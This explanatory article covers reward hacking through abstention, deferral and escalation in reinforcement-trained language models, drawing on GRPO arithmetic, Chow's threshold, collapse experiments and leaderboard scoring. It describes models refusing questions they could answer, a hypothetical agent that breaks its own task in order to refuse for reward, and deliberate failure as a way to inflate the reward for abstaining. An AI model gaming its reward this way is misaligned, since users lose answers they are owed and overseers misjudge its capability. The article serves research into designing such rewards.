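# Reward hacking through abstention, deferral and escalation in trained AI systems

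## Why AI systems are rewarded for holding back, and how the reward can be gamed

Reward hacking happens when an AI system scores well on its designers' measure while doing badly at what they wanted. Often the system does something odd to earn the score, but it can also score by doing less. A system *abstains* when it declines to answer or act, for example by replying "I don't know". It *defers* when it leaves a decision to a person or another system, and it *escalates* when it actively passes a problem, report or request to someone with authority over the task. Developers have started to reward these behaviours in training because a system that never holds back bluffs. A system trained this way may learn to hold back because doing so is rewarded, even on work it could have done well.

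In an early case from 2013, Tom Murphy VII wrote a program that learned to play Nintendo games from a short recording of him playing them. The program found bytes in the console's memory that tended to go up over the recording, treated increases in those bytes as winning, and searched for button presses that would increase them further. It played Super Mario Bros. well and Tetris terribly. In Tetris, it stacked pieces as soon as it could instead of packing them, probably because placing a piece earns a few points, and it never completed a line. When the next piece was about to end the game, the program paused the game and left it paused. Murphy had seen a similar problem while tuning the program. Pressing no buttons sometimes displaced every other candidate move, because a few of the bytes, such as frame counters and the position in the background music, go up while the player does nothing.

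### How a reward shapes a system

Murphy's program searched for a new move every few frames. A language model instead learns a *policy*, a rule for choosing its outputs. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a reply, a scorer gives the reply a number (the *reward*), and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-reward replies more likely. For a maths problem, the reward can come from an answer key. Most requests have no answer key, so developers train a second model, a *reward model*, on human or AI judgements of replies and use it to score them. In both cases, the reward is a *proxy reward*, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants.

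Many experiments on abstention use a reinforcement-learning method called GRPO, which scores each reply against other replies to the same prompt. Suppose a model writes eight replies to a question, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". If two replies are right, three are wrong and three abstain, the average reward is −0.125. Abstaining scores slightly above that average, so training makes it more likely. (GRPO also divides by the spread of the eight rewards, but this doesn't change which replies score above average.) If five replies were right and three abstained, the average would be 0.625, and training would make abstaining less likely. The effect of training on abstention therefore depends on how the model's other replies score. The model must also already abstain occasionally, because training can only reinforce replies that the model produces.

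Training on reward alone can move a model far from its original behavior, so developers usually add a *KL anchor*, a penalty that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from the starting model's. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that the anchor can't be relied on to keep a model near its original behavior when the new behavior is abstaining, though practitioners tend to trust it to do so.

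Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, put the central idea into a formal definition. Write J₁(π) for the average proxy reward that a policy π earns and J₂(π) for its average true reward. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In words, a switch from π to π′ raises the score but makes things worse. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms that matter equally to the owner. If the robot earns a point only for the attic, then cleaning the attic (score 1) beats cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen (score 0), though the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. If it earns a point each for the attic and the bedroom, no plan scores higher than another while leaving fewer rooms clean. Such safe proxies are rare. Skalse and colleagues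 prove that when policies can randomise, two reward functions that rank policies differently are unhackable only if one of them is constant.

### Why designers began to pay for "I don't know"

Most tests of language models give no credit for abstaining. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark each answer as right or wrong and give nothing for "I don't know". Only WildBench gives partial credit, and even its rubric may rank an honest "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains invented facts. Under right-or-wrong grading, a guess with probability p of being right scores p on average, while abstaining scores 0. Since p is never negative, abstaining never scores better on average than guessing, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer.

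A developer who chooses between models by accuracy can end up with the one that guesses more. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers nearly all of them, with an error rate above three quarters, yet its accuracy is slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which abstains often and makes many fewer errors. Reward models can also be biased toward guessing, which *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) traces to human annotators, who often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. Invented answers are still not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out.

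Ordinary reinforcement training tends to make models abstain less. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. They then asked the models questions that have no answer, such as maths problems that lack a necessary condition, or the question of where all the aliens are. Training cut refusal rates by more than 80% in the worst cases, and afterwards the models refused between 0% and 16% of these questions, depending on the model and test.

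To fix this, Shi and colleagues replaced only 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave a reward of 1 for refusing them. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 90% of the unanswerable maths problems in their own test set, compared with 2% after ordinary training, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 75%, compared with 0%. The refusal rate of the smallest model, a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model, barely changed. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost some accuracy on solvable problems, for instance falling from 90% to 85% on grade-school maths.

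That design gave no reward for refusing a solvable problem, but someone had to label the unanswerable problems in advance. A question that is merely hard has no such label, and whether a model should try it depends on how likely the model is to be right and how bad a mistake would be.

### Chow's threshold, and what happens when a prompt states it

The usual way to put a price on mistakes is a *three-way reward*: 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer, where λ is the *error penalty*. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

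p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−λ) = p(1 + λ) − λ.

Abstaining earns 0. So answering pays exactly when p(1 + λ) is greater than λ, or

p > λ / (1 + λ).

This is *Chow's threshold*, which Che and colleagues credit to C. K. Chow's 1970 work. With λ = 0, which is ordinary right-or-wrong grading, the threshold is 0 and the model should always guess. The threshold rises to 0.50 with λ = 1, to 4.5/5.5, or about 0.82, with λ = 4.5, and to 0.99 with λ = 100. A higher penalty therefore reduces errors, but it also reduces *coverage*, the share of questions the system handles itself.

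A designer can get the same decisions by charging nothing for mistakes and paying λ/(1 + λ) for each abstention, so a penalty of 3 is equivalent to 75% credit for "I don't know". (The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues lists a penalty of 2 for the 0.75 threshold. That is a slip, since their own formula gives 3.)

The simplest way to use the threshold would be to tell a model the penalty for a wrong answer and let it calculate whether to answer. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tried this on 11 frontier models with grade-school maths problems, medical exam questions and graduate-level science questions. They let the models abstain, told them that a wrong answer would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points, and asked them to maximise their expected score.

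The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of answers wrong, and raising the penalty for wrong answers a hundredfold changed very little. A model that gets 10% of answers wrong and the rest right scores 0.9 − 2.5 = −1.6 points per question with a penalty of 25, and −9.1 with a penalty of 100. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would have scored 0. Models tuned for step-by-step reasoning, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, had no special advantage.

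Later models do respond to stated stakes, up to a point. In the 2026 case study by Kalai and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But Moon reports in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) that, at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four still scored lower than they would have by always abstaining.

Moon's own experiments suggest that a rise in abstention can mean little. Across 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by only 0.8 percentage points. In eight other models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, the same increase changed abstention by at most 4.8 points. The models responded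 to the option to abstain and hardly at all to the threshold. These were small models answering short trivia questions, so frontier systems may well do better.

Training a model with a penalty for wrong answers works, whereas just telling it about the penalty mostly doesn't. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles with a penalty of 1, its error rate fell from 15% to below 2%, and it abstained on 60% of the complex puzzles but only 10% of the simpler ones. This is roughly what a designer would want, but it also means that a model can increase its reward by saying "I don't know."

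### Warranted and gamed abstention

Abstention is *warranted* when trying would have served the user worse, either because the question has no answer or because the chance of being right is too low given the harm a mistake would do. *Gamed abstention* is abstaining, deferring or escalating for the reward when trying would have served the user better. The two can look identical from outside. Murphy's program paused in both Tetris and Bubble Bobble, but only the Bubble Bobble pause was worthwhile. The program was on its last life there and in trouble, and it stayed paused for about a thousand frames until it found a promising sequence of moves. It then unpaused and quickly killed three monsters.

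Telling them apart requires finding out what the system could have done. For a language model, the obvious check is a *forced-answer test*, which makes the model answer the questions on which it abstained. Moon collected such answers, along with each model's rating of whether its answer was right. At a threshold of 0.5, models that had the "I abstain" line answered 7% of questions. A simple outside rule released the forced answer whenever the model's rating, recalibrated on the same questions, passed the threshold. It released answers to 46% of questions, and 71% of those answers were right. These models had not been rewarded for abstaining, so this is excess caution and not gaming, but it gives an idea of how many correct answers a high abstention rate can hide.

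Gamed abstention can come about in three ways.

**The abstention reward is too high.** Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models on multiple-choice medical questions, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and r for abstaining, where r varied between runs. Answering has the higher expected reward when p, the model's chance of being right, exceeds a threshold of (1 + r)/2. Granite-3.3-2B, an IBM model, gets about 47% of the questions right if it has to answer them all. With r at −0.5 (threshold 0.25), it never abstained. With r at 0 (threshold 0.50), it abstained on 78% of questions, and with r at 0.3 (threshold 0.65), on all of them.

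The test set had only about 100 questions, but a swing from 0% to 100% is unlikely to be noise. It is consistent with a model that can barely tell its good answers from its bad ones. For such a model, once the threshold passes its average accuracy, abstaining has the higher expected reward on every question. Qwen-3-4B, which starts at 67.5% accuracy, abstained on 41% of questions when the reward for abstaining was highest.

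**Training can produce too much abstention even when the penalty for mistakes is right.** Suppose a penalty of 4.5 correctly reflects the harm of a mistake, and the starting model answers everything with 50% accuracy. It earns 0.5 − 2.25 = −1.75 per question, so almost any shift towards abstaining raises its average reward. If the model becomes less ready to answer across the board, rather than question by question, it also abstains where it would be right 95% of the time and would earn 0.725 by answering. Che and colleagues show that the reward signal and the pull of the KL anchor can then fade together, which leaves little to bring the model back from *abstention collapse*, a state in which it abstains on nearly everything. The resulting policy earns less reward than it could, because abstaining raised the average during training and the habit spread to questions where answering would earn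 more.

**The agent creates the situation in which holding back is rewarded.** An agent that can edit files can sometimes change the task it was given, which a model that only answers questions cannot do. Suppose the rule used by Shi and colleagues, which gives a full point for refusing an unanswerable problem, were applied to an agent that can delete a condition needed to solve the problem. A task that the agent would solve 60% of the time is worth 0.6 points on average if it tries, and 1 if it breaks the task first and then refuses. This example is hypothetical, but an agent that would get more reward switched off than running has a similar incentive. The Tetris pause also comes close to this, since the program itself put the game into a state where it could not lose.

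Not everyone would call it "hacking" when a model abstains too much because the reward for abstaining is too high. Jha and colleagues describe Granite's shift toward abstaining as "high reward sensitivity" and treat the abstention reward as a parameter to tune. Mohamadi and colleagues regard a model that abstains heavily as specialized for settings where errors have very serious consequences. On this view, the designer made the mistake by setting the reward too high, and the policy did what it was rewarded for.

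The definition by Skalse and colleagues applies regardless of who was at fault. Suppose a model would get a question right 60% of the time, and a correct answer is worth 1 both in training and to the user. A wrong answer loses 4.5 in training but only 1 for the user. On average, answering is then worth −1.2 in training and +0.2 to the user, while abstaining is worth 0 in both cases. Abstaining therefore raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward, which is all the definition requires. The fact that a model did exactly what it was rewarded for can't distinguish a badly set reward from a hacked one, because the same is true of the system that paused Tetris and of a boat that Skalse and colleagues mention, which spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the race track.

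The objection is partly right, because the verdict depends on how much a mistake harms the user, which the training logs don't record. If the true harm is 4.5, not answering the same question is the correct decision.

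## Setting the price of "I don't know" in question answering

A designer who knows how much harm a wrong answer does still has to decide what an abstention is worth. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) treats it as the value of whatever happens next, such as passing the question to a human expert or a stronger model. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and the stronger model is right 80% of the time but costs the equivalent of 0.1 to run. Abstaining is then worth 0.7, so the first model should abstain whenever its chance of being right is below 0.7.

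Davidov and colleagues apply this rule while the model is still writing. A small network reads the language model's internal activations and estimates the chance that the answer will be right, and generation stops when the estimate drops below the value assigned to abstaining. Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, got 16% of a set of olympiad maths problems right. With the rule set to stop 90% of its answers, 64% of the remaining ones were right, against 34% for the baseline methods. The language model receives no reward for abstaining in this design, so it has none to game. Most researchers instead reward abstention during training, and then even a carefully chosen reward can produce a model that abstains on everything.

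### Four penalties on grade-school maths

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on grade-school word problems. The prompt allowed "I don't know", and training used the three-way reward with an error penalty of λ. Before training, the model was right on 70.1% of the problems it answered. Solving Chow's threshold for the penalty gives a break-even value of 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34, for a model with that accuracy. Bottman and Oblomkov trained the model for 100 steps at penalties above and below this value, then tested it on 500 new problems.

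| Penalty λ | Accuracy needed for answering to pay | Abstention after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 (a quarter of break-even) | 0.37 | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.88 (0.8 times) | 0.65 | 3% |
| 2.93 (1.25 times) | 0.75 | 6% |
| 9.38 (four times) | 0.90 | 99% or more (two runs) |

The model had abstained on 2% of problems before training, so the two lower penalties changed almost nothing. At four times the break-even penalty, it abstained on every problem it had previously solved in all eight tries. A few of those may have been close calls, since a model with a 90% success rate on a problem will solve it in all eight tries 43% of the time. But on the problems it reliably solved, the model lost nearly a full point each time it abstained, so it was abstaining too much even under the reward that produced this behavior.

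Chow's threshold applies to each question separately, but the model didn't follow it on individual questions. Below the break-even penalty, it still answered most of the problems where its success rate was so low that abstaining would have had a higher expected reward. At the highest penalty, it stopped answering problems it always got right. Whether it answered a question depended more on its average accuracy than on its chance of getting that question right, because a training update on one question also changes the model's behaviour on others.

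The run at 1.25 times break-even was the exception. The model needed 75% accuracy for answering to score better than abstaining, and it started at 70%, yet it still answered 94% of the test problems. Its accuracy on the problems it answered passed 75% within 40 steps. Some of that gain could have come from skipping hard problems, but accuracy also rose to 79% in the runs with the lowest penalty, where the model skipped almost nothing. When the model did abstain, it did so more often on harder problems, skipping 11% of those it had solved at most five times out of eight and 1% of the rest.

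### A sure payment against an uncertain one

Bottman and Oblomkov explain these results with a rule that covers more than abstention. Adding λ to all three rewards leaves the differences between them unchanged. A wrong answer then earns 0, "I don't know" earns λ and a right answer earns 1 + λ. The model is choosing between a certain reward b = λ and an attempt that earns r = 1 + λ with probability p.

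Suppose that k of the n replies to a question take the sure payment and the other n − k are attempts. The average reward in the group is expected to be [kb + (n − k)pr]/n. GRPO scores each reply by its distance from that average, which gives

- (n − k)/n × (b − pr) for a reply that takes the sure payment,
- k/n × (pr − b) for an attempt.

The fractions in front are positive in any group that contains both kinds of reply, so training favours attempts when pr/b is above 1 and the guaranteed reward when it is below 1, whatever the proportion of each. In the maths experiment, the ratio fell from 1.90 at the lowest penalty to 1.07, 0.94 and then 0.78 at the highest.

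Most of Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments concern a different guaranteed reward, given for an unchecked claim. In one task, a model says whether a Python function is correct. Answering "correct" always earns b, so the model can bluff by saying it about a buggy function. Answering "buggy" earns r only if the model supplies an input on which the function fails. In the other task, which uses puzzles in Datalog, a simple logic language, the model says whether a goal follows from some facts and rules. "It follows" earns b even without a valid proof, while "it doesn't follow" earns r only with a complete list of what does follow, which a program checks. The roles look reversed in maths, where the safe claim is a false "I don't know", but the arithmetic is the same.

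Across seven combinations of task and starting model, no run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse. Some runs with ratios slightly below 1 also avoided collapse, including the maths run at 0.94. To test whether improvement during training explained this, Bottman and Oblomkov used the Datalog puzzles to compare their checker with a lottery that gave a reward of r for any attempt, valid or not, with probability 0.77, the model's starting success rate. The two methods give the same average reward at the start, but under the lottery a model can't increase its reward by getting better at the puzzles.

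At a ratio of 0.95, all four models trained with the checker at first gave fewer honest answers on puzzles whose goal doesn't follow. The share fell to between 6% and 48%, then recovered to between 68% and 85% by step 160. All four lottery models ended at 0% or 1%. The checked models' success rate had risen from 0.77 to about 0.86, which raises the ratio to about 1.06.

Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race because, while the ratio is below 1, attempts become rarer and the model improves only through those it still makes. At 0.80, the attempts always ran out first. They also simulated the race to predict results on harder puzzles at a ratio of 0.92. The simulation gave each of three checked runs a 4–13% chance of recovering within 160 steps and predicted that all three lottery runs would collapse. No checked run recovered in time, and every lottery run collapsed. They ran no lottery on the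 maths problems, so the evidence that improvement rescued the 0.94 run is its rising accuracy.

The rule may need adjusting for standard GRPO, because these runs left out the usual division by the spread of rewards. That division changes how much each question counts. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that including it would lower the threshold on one of their Datalog models from about 1 to 0.77, but they didn't train a model with it. Their models were small, with at most 3.8 billion parameters, and many of their results near the threshold come from a single run.

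### Early dips and overpayment

Every grade-school problem has an answer, so "I don't know" is never the ideal reply there. In the code task, half of the functions really are correct. Training the model to say "correct" about those also makes it more likely to say "correct" about buggy ones. With this effect included, a training step makes the model more honest when

p̃r/b > 1 + κ.

Here p̃ is the success rate of attempts, weighted toward items on which the model still gives both verdicts. κ is the push from items where the unchecked verdict is right, relative to the push from those where it is a bluff. κ depends on the payoffs, on how many items of each kind still get both verdicts, and on how much an update on one kind changes the verdict on the other. It starts large and shrinks as the model settles on the right verdict for the correct functions.

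A run with a ratio slightly above 1 can therefore perform much worse before it improves. At a ratio of 1.25, a 3-billion-parameter coding model flagged 66% of buggy functions at the start, 1% after 20 steps, and only 39% after 100. When Bottman and Oblomkov trained it on buggy functions alone, the rate did not drop first, and the model flagged 92% of them after ten steps. By step 30, however, it no longer labeled any correct function as correct.

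Raising r also removes the dip, but raising it too far causes false alarms. At a ratio of 2, the two code models recognized correct functions as correct 79% and 78% of the time, about as often as before training. At a ratio of 3, these rates fell to 45% and 52%.

Refusals learned on unanswerable questions should also spread to answerable ones when training mixes the two, though Bottman and Oblomkov didn't test this. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, saw a similar pattern in search agents, which look things up in Wikipedia before they answer. When 30% of the training questions were unanswerable, an agent trained from scratch refused 52% of the test questions, and its accuracy fell from 47% to 31%. An agent that had first learned to search from worked examples refused only 2% after the same training, so the result depends heavily on the starting model. In *The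 Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, models trained only on answerable problems made the opposite error and mostly stopped refusing unanswerable ones.

### Starting generous

A model that has already improved can keep trying at a reward level that would have made it collapse at the start. This suggests rewarding attempts generously at first and reducing the reward later. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a Datalog model for 100 steps at a ratio of 3, then cut the reward to the level that had been 0.95 for the original model. The share of honest answers stayed between 89% and 99%, without the deep dip of models trained at that level throughout. When they used the lottery instead of the checker in the first phase, the share fell to 29% after the cut before recovering to 83%.

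The schedule made a bigger difference on the harder puzzles. After a first phase that rewarded only valid proofs and lists, three runs never dropped below 67% honest and ended at 78–82%. Three runs trained with the lower reward from the start ended at 20–47%.

For abstention, the equivalent would be to start with a low error penalty and raise it as the model improves. In the maths experiment, the model trained at the lowest penalty reached 79% accuracy. Its break-even penalty would be 0.79/0.21, or about 3.8, compared with 2.34 before training. A designer could then probably raise the penalty to 3 without a collapse, though nobody tested this.

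### What the collapsed models still represent

A model that always answers "it follows" might have lost the ability to tell the two kinds of puzzle apart. To test this, Bottman and Oblomkov used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. They fitted the probe before reinforcement learning and applied it unchanged to ten collapsed Datalog models. Given one puzzle of each kind, the probe still ranked them correctly 92–99% of the time.

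Training had therefore changed what the models reported, but their activations still differed between puzzles whose goal follows and puzzles whose goal doesn't. The activations had also shifted, so the probe, with its original cutoff, classed 55–98% of the puzzles whose goal doesn't follow as ones whose goal does, much as the models now did. "Bluffing" is a slightly strong word for this, but a model that had lost the distinction would have scored near 50% on the ranking test. Bottman and Oblomkov didn't probe the maths models, where a forced-answer test would be a simpler way to find out what they could still do.

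### Fixed payments

The simplest alternative is to use a fixed reward for abstaining. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with retrieved documents. Wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, and right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. They then repeated the training with a lower and a higher reward for abstaining.

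| Payment for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward for "I don't know" from −0.5 to 0 reduced right answers by 1.1 points and wrong answers by 7.5 points, which is a good trade for almost anyone. Raising it from 0 to 0.5 reduced right answers by 6.1 points and wrong answers by only 3.6 points.

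Wei and colleagues conclude that a neutral reward for abstaining is best, but their main score is right answers minus wrong ones, which also counts an abstention as 0. For a user who values an abstention at half a right answer, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 scores higher, at 51.6 points to 49.2. These results support matching the reward to the real value of abstaining more than they support always keeping it neutral.

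Training with a neutral reward for abstaining did transfer well to grade-school maths, which wasn't part of that training. The model abstained on 3% of problems and got 85% right. Wei and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on examples labelled "I don't know", without reinforcement learning, and it abstained on 91% of the maths problems.

The same reward for abstaining can have very different effects depending on the starting model. Jha and colleagues trained Granite-3.3-2B on competition maths with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining. Before training, the model almost never said "I don't know", so there was little to reinforce. After training, it abstained on 0% of problems and got 66% right. When they first fine-tuned the model to say "I don't know" to questions it had got wrong, then trained it with the same reward, it abstained on 81% of problems and got 9% right.

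The fine-tuning also seems to have made the model worse at maths. Even at a reward of −0.95 for abstaining, nearly as bad as the score for a mistake, only 27% of its attempts were right, compared with about half before. At 27% accuracy, the break-even reward is 2 × 0.27 − 1, or −0.46. Abstention rose from 44% at a reward of −0.5 to 81% at −0.25, so the model switched to mostly abstaining roughly where Bottman and Oblomkov's rule predicts.

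### Payments that follow ability

A fixed reward for refusing is also the same for easy and hard questions. Zhang and colleagues found that even a tiny one can ruin the training of search agents that start from scratch. They gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.05 for a refusal, and the agent ended up refusing 99.9% of questions. Answering should bring a higher average reward for any agent that is right more than 5% of the time, and with no reward for refusing, the same agent learned to get 49% right.

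Zhang and colleagues attribute this to laziness, meaning that a refusal is much easier to produce than a multi-step search. GRPO probably made it worse by dividing by the spread of rewards within each group. If seven of eight replies are wrong and one is a refusal, the refusal gets the same high score as a lone right answer would, whether its reward is 0.05 or 1. An untrained agent is likely to produce many such groups.

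The proposed remedy, AWA-RL, sets the reward for refusing each question according to how often a model trained without abstention answers it correctly. If that rate is p (with a minimum of 0.05), the reward starts at 1 − p^γ, where γ is a "courage" setting between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, answering has a higher expected reward than refusing when the chance of being right is above 0.5. With γ = 0.2, this threshold falls to about 0.25.

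A second part of the formula corrects the refusal rate in each batch of questions. If the measured rates imply that the agent should refuse 20% of a batch, the reward for refusing drops to −1 when it refuses every question and rises to 1 when it refuses none.

AWA-RL prevented the collapse. The agent trained from scratch with γ = 0.2 refused 25% of questions and got 46% right. For the agent that had first learned from worked examples, the fairest comparison is with a fixed reward of 0.2 for refusing, because the two methods produced almost the same share of wrong answers (28% with AWA-RL and 27% with the fixed reward). AWA-RL got 53% of questions right, compared with 49% for the fixed reward. This gain requires an extra measurement pass over the training questions and tuning γ.

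*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids the separate measurement by using the several replies that GRPO already samples for each question. It calculates p̂, the share of attempts in the group that are right, and sets the reward for abstaining to 1 − 2p̂. This reward is 1 if every attempt fails, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed. The average reward for an attempt is 2p̂ − 1, so abstaining still gets the higher reward exactly when p̂ is below 0.5, as it does under TruthRL's neutral reward. The new reward only doubles the gap between the two choices.

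Adding this adjustment for abstaining directly to the reward raises the group average on hard questions, which weakens the signal from the rare right answers. Accuracy fell by 0.76 percentage points when Pan and colleagues tried it. TIAR therefore adds the adjustment to the scores of the abstaining replies after GRPO has normalised them. It beat the neutral reward for abstaining on 17 of 31 test sets, by a measure that penalises both missed and needless abstentions, with nearly unchanged accuracy. Each method had only one training run, so this is weak evidence of an improvement. TIAR also can't correct a model that has collapsed into always abstaining, because if all the replies to a question abstain, there are no attempts from which to estimate p̂, and the adjustment is zero.

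### Can a model gain by failing?

TIAR gives a larger reward for abstaining when the model's attempts fail, which raises the worry that it rewards failure. Suppose a model would get a question right 60% of the time. If it always answers, it earns 0.2 on average. If it abstains in seven replies out of eight and deliberately gets the eighth wrong, then p̂ is 0 and each abstention earns 1. The average over the group is then (7 − 1)/8, or 0.75, so failing on purpose is clearly better when judged by total reward.

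However, GRPO doesn't train on the total reward. The wrong reply benefits the seven abstaining replies, but it gets the lowest score in the group and becomes less likely. A model trained this way shouldn't learn to fail on purpose, at least not directly. The risk is greater if a developer chooses between trained models by their total reward, or if a model fails for a fixable reason, such as reasoning too briefly. Training would then reward the model for abstaining on questions it could have learned to answer. These are inferences from the formula, not experimental findings.

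AWA-RL freezes the estimate, so nothing the model does later can change the measured rate. This should remove even the indirect reward for failing, though that is also an inference. A model could still gain by doing badly while Zhang and colleagues measure it, but its training until then has rewarded only right answers. The batch correction changes during training, but it counts refusals, not failures.

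But a frozen estimate of what the model knows goes out of date as the model learns. Wei and colleagues tested a version of TruthRL that sampled 256 answers to each question before training, then gave a full point for abstaining on questions where none of those answers was right. The score on CRAG (right minus wrong answers) fell from 37.2 to 32.7. They attribute the drop to changes in the model's knowledge after the sampling.

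A designer could also lower the reward for abstaining when the model fails more often. Bottman and Oblomkov mention a method by Arora and colleagues that keeps the reward for a safe fallback at a fixed multiple of the model's running success rate. The ratio of the expected reward for answering to the reward for abstaining, pr/b, then stays constant during training.

### The price on a leaderboard

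Public benchmarks also assign a score to "I don't know", which gives developers who compete on them a reason to train models to suit that scoring. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions for the company Artificial Analysis. A model's score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the error penalty is 1 and an abstention scores 0. Only three of the first 36 models scored above zero, led by Claude 4.1 Opus with 4.8. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that never answered would have come fourth, but even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions. Gemini 3 Pro then took the lead with 13 points, when four of 40 models were above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

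The best models' scores have since risen far above 0, which is still the score for always abstaining. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The rise isn't due to an easier test, since the new version dropped questions that had become too easy.

The choice of penalty still affects the order at the top. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and its score of 46 implies that it gets about 22% of questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's published figures imply that it gets about 59% right and 5% wrong. Fable 5.1 would be ahead of Carbon if errors carried no penalty, but Carbon is ahead with any penalty above roughly 0.5.

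Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, the share of a model's non-correct responses that are wrong answers rather than abstentions, so a model can score very well by abstaining. Earlier in 2026, Artificial Analysis listed the tiny model MiniCPM5-1B as the best, at 1%. A model that small can't know most of the answers, so it presumably abstained on nearly every question it didn't get right.

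Gemini 4 Argon currently leads on that measure with a rate of 4%, compared with 11% for Carbon, but it isn't among the top three by score. Those figures imply that Argon answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly, at least ten percentage points fewer than Carbon. Argon may lack the knowledge to answer more questions correctly, or it may be abstaining on questions it would have got right. Only a forced-answer test could distinguish these explanations.

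## Models that fall silent on questions they can answer

Che and colleagues trained small models with a three-way reward, and the models almost completely stopped answering a set of questions. When forced to answer, they got about 95% of them right. The error penalty was 4.5, so answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining on any question with a chance of success above 0.82, and the models were silent on questions that met this threshold. Bottman and Oblomkov's maths model did the same at the highest penalty. Che and colleagues offer a mathematical account of how this happens and when to expect it.

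### Three conditions for collapse

In their analysis, a three-way reward drives a model into silence only when all of the following are true:

- Answering everything loses reward on average, which means that the model's average accuracy on the training questions is below Chow's threshold.
- The questions share a bounded internal readout. The model decides whether to answer from an internal signal, roughly a confidence level, that varies within a fixed range, and the same few parameters turn this signal into a decision for every question.
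- Abstention is a discrete action. In training, the model either answers or abstains, and an abstention earns 0 whatever the model knows.

Bottman and Oblomkov derived the same condition on average accuracy in a different way. Their ratio pr/b is below 1 exactly when average accuracy is below Chow's threshold. The condition is easy to meet: most models on the first AA-Omniscience leaderboard, which Che and colleagues cite, scored below zero with a penalty of only 1. The leaders now score well above zero, but even Claude Fable 5.1 would score below zero with any penalty above about 3.1.

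The shared readout matters because it lets training on hard questions change whether the model answers easy ones. If training could adjust the tendency to answer separately for each question, the model would learn to answer the easy questions and skip the hard ones, following Chow's threshold. Che and colleagues prove this for a model with one free parameter per question, but a neural network can't adjust each question independently.

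The readout's limited range affects how long the silence lasts. In simulations, a model whose internal signal had no upper limit started answering again by time 10,000 and recovered completely. A model with a bounded signal that only weakly separated easy questions from hard ones still answered no questions at time 10 million.

### Why the anchor lets go

Let v be a number that describes how inclined the model is to answer a question. The model answers with probability

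σ(v) = 1 / (1 + e^(−v)),

which is 88% at v = 2, 50% at v = 0 and about 0.1% at v = −7. If the model's chance of being right is q, answering earns m = (1 + λ)q − λ on average and abstaining earns 0, so the expected reward is σ(v) × m. Training changes v in proportion to the slope of this reward, σ′(v) × m, where

σ′(v) = σ(v) × (1 − σ(v)).

The factor σ′(v) is 0.25 at v = 0 but only about 0.0009 at v = −7. Intuitively, it shrinks because a model that answers one time in a thousand receives the reward for answering only that often.

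The KL anchor should prevent the model from getting that far. One might picture it as a spring that pulls harder the further the model moves from its starting behavior. But when Che and colleagues work out the slope of the KL penalty, it contains the same factor. With v₀ for the starting value of v and β for the strength of the anchor, the total push on v is

σ′(v) × [m − β(v − v₀)].

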